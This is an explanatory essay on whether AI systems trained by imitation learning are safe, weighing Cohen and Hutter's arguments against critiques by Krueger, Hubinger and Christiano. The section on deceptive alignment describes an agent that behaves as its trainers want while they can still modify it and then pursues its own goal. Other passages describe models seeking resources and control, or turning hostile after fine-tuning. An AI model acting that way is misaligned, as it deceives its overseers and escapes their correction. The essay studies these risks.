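Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation must carefully defend every step of the argument. Their conclusion covers only extinction, and imitation can still cause other harms. A model that accurately imitates a swindler will swindle people, and cloning alone made the model that researchers fine-tuned on flawed code broadly hostile.

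A critic in an online discussion of the paper accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. The critic argued that nobody has ever controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, that some people would surely take the chance if they had it, and that a faithful imitator with that much power might too. A defender replied that people usually gain power gradually and that few want so much of it. The critic seems right that we can't learn from history what people would do with abilities they never had. Step 2 still gives some protection against extinction, but not against tyranny. The argument is therefore most convincing for an imitator whose abilities and circumstances resemble those of the people it copies.

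### Copying someone who plans

David Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something like the planning process behind people's decisions, because that is a good way to predict them. But it probably won't learn exactly the right process. For example, the person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. The model might then seek resources and control as a means to its goals, even though the person never did.

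In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, "accomplish X" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". If some of the recorded actions look optimal, the learner may adopt the simpler concept and act optimally in similar situations. For most goals, the optimal plan might begin by taking control of everything that could interfere.

They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones is needlessly complicated. People also never act optimally in the sense the argument requires. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working hard but not optimally, because an optimal planner would first have taken over the world to make success more certain.

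Ordinary behaviour can quickly become strong evidence against the unlimited planner. Suppose that leaving out the human limits makes a program 20 bits shorter. If each extra bit halves a program's initial weight, as in Cohen and colleagues' ideal clone, the unlimited planner starts with odds of about a million to one in its favour. If each day of the person's recorded actions is twice as probable under the human-like planner, the odds are even after 20 days and about a million to one against the unlimited planner after 40.

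When a commenter made a similar point, Krueger called it a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it was. He imagined that a neural network might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits, making it dangerous in between. This seems possible, but in ordinary cloning the half-trained model only predicts recorded actions, and nobody carries out its predictions. The dangerous period would matter more if training stopped too early, or if the learner acted during training, as it does in DAgger. Krueger had also listed the possibility that small errors in the copy are harmless, and was very uncertain how important the problem is.

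### An imitator that only pretends

A model can also behave well in training for the wrong reason. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described *deceptive alignment*, in which a model has its own goal but does what its trainers want while they can still modify it.

They illustrate the incentive with an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid, although its trainers want it to reach corner A. It will make five runs, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B straight away, the trainers will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in those two runs, it can go to B in the last three. To reason like this, the agent needs a goal that extends beyond the next modification, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the modifications will end.

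Training a network to imitate people might produce a goal-directed part within it, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent. The subagent could make the network imitate people well during training, then pursue its own goal after deployment. The network's predictions during training could be as good as those of an imitator without a subagent, so the training loss wouldn't distinguish the two.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 examples involve reinforcement learners, so the argument needs a separate defence for imitators. They also give two reasons why they think it fails for imitators.

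One argument concerns what the subagent would believe. The subagent exists only because it helps the network predict accurately, and each prediction is finished before the next update. It has never seen its choices affect anything outside that computation. It needs to know about the world to predict people, but it doesn't need a theory of how its own choices change the world after training. Adding one makes its model of the consequences of its actions more complex.

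The other reason is that the subagent couldn't protect itself. Another part of the network must predict what a person would do. During training, the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output, and a constant "yes" would do this just as well, so training will tend to repurpose the subagent's parameters. The subagent can't steer this, because it can only approve or not, while each update adjusts a huge number of parameters. Even if the two parts share parameters, the scheming should fade. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If training continues with pictures alone, the network gradually loses its ability to name artists.

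They acknowledge that this second reason is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. A subagent that approves every output also does little harm to the predictions, so the pressure to remove it could be weak. The reason about beliefs may be less secure for language models, since the text they imitate describes how developers train and deploy such models. A network could use these facts to infer its own situation, but having this information doesn't give it a goal that the information would help it achieve.

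The two sides disagree less about the training of language models than this exchange suggests. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider pretraining "relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents". They hope that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings can deal with the remaining risk.

### A demon in the data

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments in total. The strongest of the remaining four is probably one that Christiano published in 2016, because it doesn't depend on training going wrong. It applies even to an ideal predictor that considers every possible program. Cohen and Hutter call it the *Cartesian demon* argument, after Descartes' worry that an evil spirit might be producing everything he saw.

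One possible explanation for a set of recorded human actions is that intelligent beings in some other world are generating them. These beings have realised that a predictor might be simulating them to explain data like ours. They pick an important world at random and reproduce its data. If the data happens to match our recordings, they can later insert a well-timed "mistake" that leads people to build an AI serving their interests. "Intelligent beings pursue their interests" is a short description, so the predictor might give this explanation significant weight and output the mistake too. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano thinks the argument is only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

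They reply that the beings don't make the explanation shorter. To match our data, the beings have to select our world from a collection of important and exploitable worlds, and then select the right place in it. A rival program can make the same selections directly, using the same amount of information, without having to describe the beings. If describing the beings and their scheme takes 30 extra bits, their explanation gets about a billionth of the rival's weight.

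The reply assumes that a program describing the collection of worlds directly can be at least as short as one describing beings who would work it out. This is plausible, but nobody knows how to measure either length. The argument is also far from how present neural networks work, since they don't search through all possible programs.

### Does a good imitation stay good?

All three disputes are over whether an advanced imitator will imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter argue that training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from humans. But training measures this only in recorded situations, and the critics worry about situations where the system could gain something by behaving differently. The question is whether the simplest accurate explanation of ordinary human behaviour also holds in those situations.

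Cohen and Hutter give good reasons to expect that a very capable imitator of humans would usually be safe, but these don't reduce the risk to zero. With Bengio and Russell, they also produced the earlier result that even an ideal clone can't rule out sudden reward-seeking after a new event. If the probability of this behaviour is one in a million, as in the earlier example, a single imitator that samples its actions would almost never show it. But if a million copies each met such an event and sampled independently, we would expect about one of them to show it.

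The two papers are therefore compatible. A probability this low may be acceptable for one imitator but not for a very large number of them. Nobody knows the actual probability for a trained network.

### When the imitator has different abilities

So far we have assumed that the imitator can do what the human does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argues that most realistic systems can't match people exactly in any rich domain, and that this undermines the guarantee.

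Suppose a human demonstrates how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost the same way as the human. Would the robot imitate the human better by stacking the blocks slowly or by making the pile collapse?

If the robot always fails, its behaviour has a probability of 0.05 under the human's policy, so

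KL(robot‖human) = 1 × ln(1/0.05) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

If the robot always stacks slowly, it does something the human never does, and KL(robot‖human) is 1 × ln(1/0), which is infinite. KL(human‖robot) is also infinite, because the robot never stacks quickly and the sum therefore includes the term 0.95 × ln(0.95/0).

| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt by each looks the same | 5% | 0% |
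| KL(robot‖human) | about 3.0 | infinite |
| KL(human‖robot) | infinite | infinite |
| Best accuracy at telling the two apart, with equal numbers of attempts | 97.5% | 100% |
| Attempts in which the robot stacks the blocks | 0% | 100% |

None of the similarity measures ranks the behaviour we want above failing, and three of them rank failing higher. Cloning uses the order KL(human‖robot), which doesn't distinguish between the two behaviours, so which one the robot learned would depend on details of the training method.

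A few slow demonstrations wouldn't change this much. Suppose the human stacked slowly once in a thousand attempts. The robot can only fail or stack slowly, and it could minimise KL(robot‖human) by doing these in the same ratio as the human, which is 50 failures to one slow success. It would then fail about 98% of the time.

The robot should stack the blocks slowly if the alternative is failure, but the human has no reason to demonstrate this, because stacking quickly is the best way for a human to do it. To choose slow stacking over failure, the robot needs information about the goal, which is to get the blocks stacked. Comparing its behaviour with the human's doesn't provide that information. We therefore don't even want a system that never does anything its user wouldn't do.

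For this reason, Christiano falls back on maximisation. The robot could maximise an inferred reward for stacked blocks, or a person's rating of how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this the only response that we really understand at the moment, but both options bring back the risk of optimising an imperfect score.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a possible way to avoid this problem, using a game with three players. An evaluator tries to tell the human's attempts from the machine's. The machine tries to pass as the human, while the human tries to pass as the machine but always completes the task. In the block-stacking example, the human would start to stack slowly, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. No part of the system optimises the outcome, since only the human cares whether the blocks end up stacked.

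The method works only for tasks that the human and the machine can do in the same way. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine won't learn to move at all. The evaluator's judgements also have to be clear enough for the human to adapt to them. Christiano sees the method as a reason to be optimistic about finding a solution, but many challenges remain before anyone could use it.

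### Is there a ceiling on performance?

An imitator might be safe because it can't do much more than people can. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied this limit in theory and in chess. Suppose several experts contribute equally to the data in every situation. A perfect imitator then acts like a random mixture of them, so its expected reward is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's.

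The imitator can do better at a lower *temperature*, a setting that concentrates its choices on the most probable actions. Suppose three players each find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise each makes a different blunder. An imitator trained equally on all three would give the best move a probability of 40% and each blunder 20%, so if it always picked the most probable move, it would play the best one every time. If all three players made the same blunder instead, the imitator would make it every time.

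Zhang and colleagues trained models on the written moves of human games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on players rated up to 1000 and another only on players rated up to 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, and they found that a model's ability to surpass the players it was trained on depends on diverse data.

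*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes three ways an imitator can outperform the people it learns from. It can average out their mistakes, which the paper calls "skill denoising". It can also combine the knowledge of specialists who mostly stay within their own fields, or learn to put pieces of knowledge together in ways that no single expert did. The paper's framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Skill denoising doesn't weaken the safety argument, because averaging out mistakes makes unusual actions even rarer. New combinations of knowledge could weaken it, because they may give the imitator abilities that no person has had.

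Christiano proposes another way past the ceiling, in which the demonstrator uses AI. A person might direct an assistant that handles basic movements, and a second system could learn from the results to perform the whole task. He argues in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that performance could then radically exceed human abilities, although he calls it an open question whether this approach can make full use of the available AI. He thinks the key problem with mimicry is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the goal by other means.

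AI assistance also weakens the argument for safety. The fact that people have never done something is less reliable evidence that a person with powerful AI assistants wouldn't do it, and the imitator may copy the assistants' errors along with the person's judgement.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) argues that imitation learning can't fully capture how people keep learning. Suppose developers train a language-model-like network to imitate a reinforcement learner as it improves at an Atari game over a million steps, then freeze the network's parameters. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could reproduce the whole learning process. According to the essay, a real network can't, because its parameters stay fixed while the learner's changed at every step. By the same argument, the network might imitate a person as he is today, or after a month of studying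 a branch of mathematics, but it couldn't imitate someone who spends years building a field that is absent from its training data. The essay argues from mechanism and doesn't test the claim.

In a related debate, a supporter of imitation replied that better algorithms might copy people faithfully over longer periods, including how they learn. If that proves impossible, developers can either freeze the imitator, so that it stops improving, or let it learn by some other method, so that it is no longer a pure imitator.

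### What would the expert do here?

Imitation may also generalise less well than pursuing a reward. In an online discussion, one commenter gave the example of a warehouse, where imitation might be good enough for picking goods out of crates. But organising the whole facility takes creativity, which the commenter doubted imitation could provide.

The reply was that both kinds of learner face similar questions in a new situation. A reward maximiser has to work out which behaviour will earn reward, and an imitator what the expert would do. Both can use the same models and simulations. In "Against mimicry", Christiano likewise notes that a planning algorithm can help predict which plan a person will follow.

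The reply is convincing for situations that the expert could handle. An imitator that has learned how the expert responds to a parcel's position can find the parcel in a new place, and some language-model clones coped well with new rules after training on more varied demonstrations. But when the expert would be at a loss, a good imitator will be too, or will ask for help, while a reward maximiser will look for whatever scores highest. It may find a cure that no expert would have thought of, or an action that scores well only because of an error in the reward.

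### Systems that are only partly imitators

Today's leading language models start as imitators, but Cohen and colleagues describe the final models as reinforcement learners that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. Cohen and Hutter's argument covers the predictive model. They consider the risk much greater from reinforcement learners and similar agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible instead of as human-like as possible, and they want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators.

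The argument that an imitator would be safe doesn't cover an imitator that is then trained further. In one commenter's example, a Pac-Man player learns from people who are kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind when its developers train it to maximise the score. A KL penalty would slow this change but might not prevent it.

Cohen and Hutter's argument also doesn't cover all cloning. Some of the most successful fine-tuning described earlier used answers from models already trained by reinforcement learning. A student trained on such answers is an imitator in the technical sense, but its demonstrator isn't human, so we can't use the first two steps of the argument to predict what a faithful copy would do.
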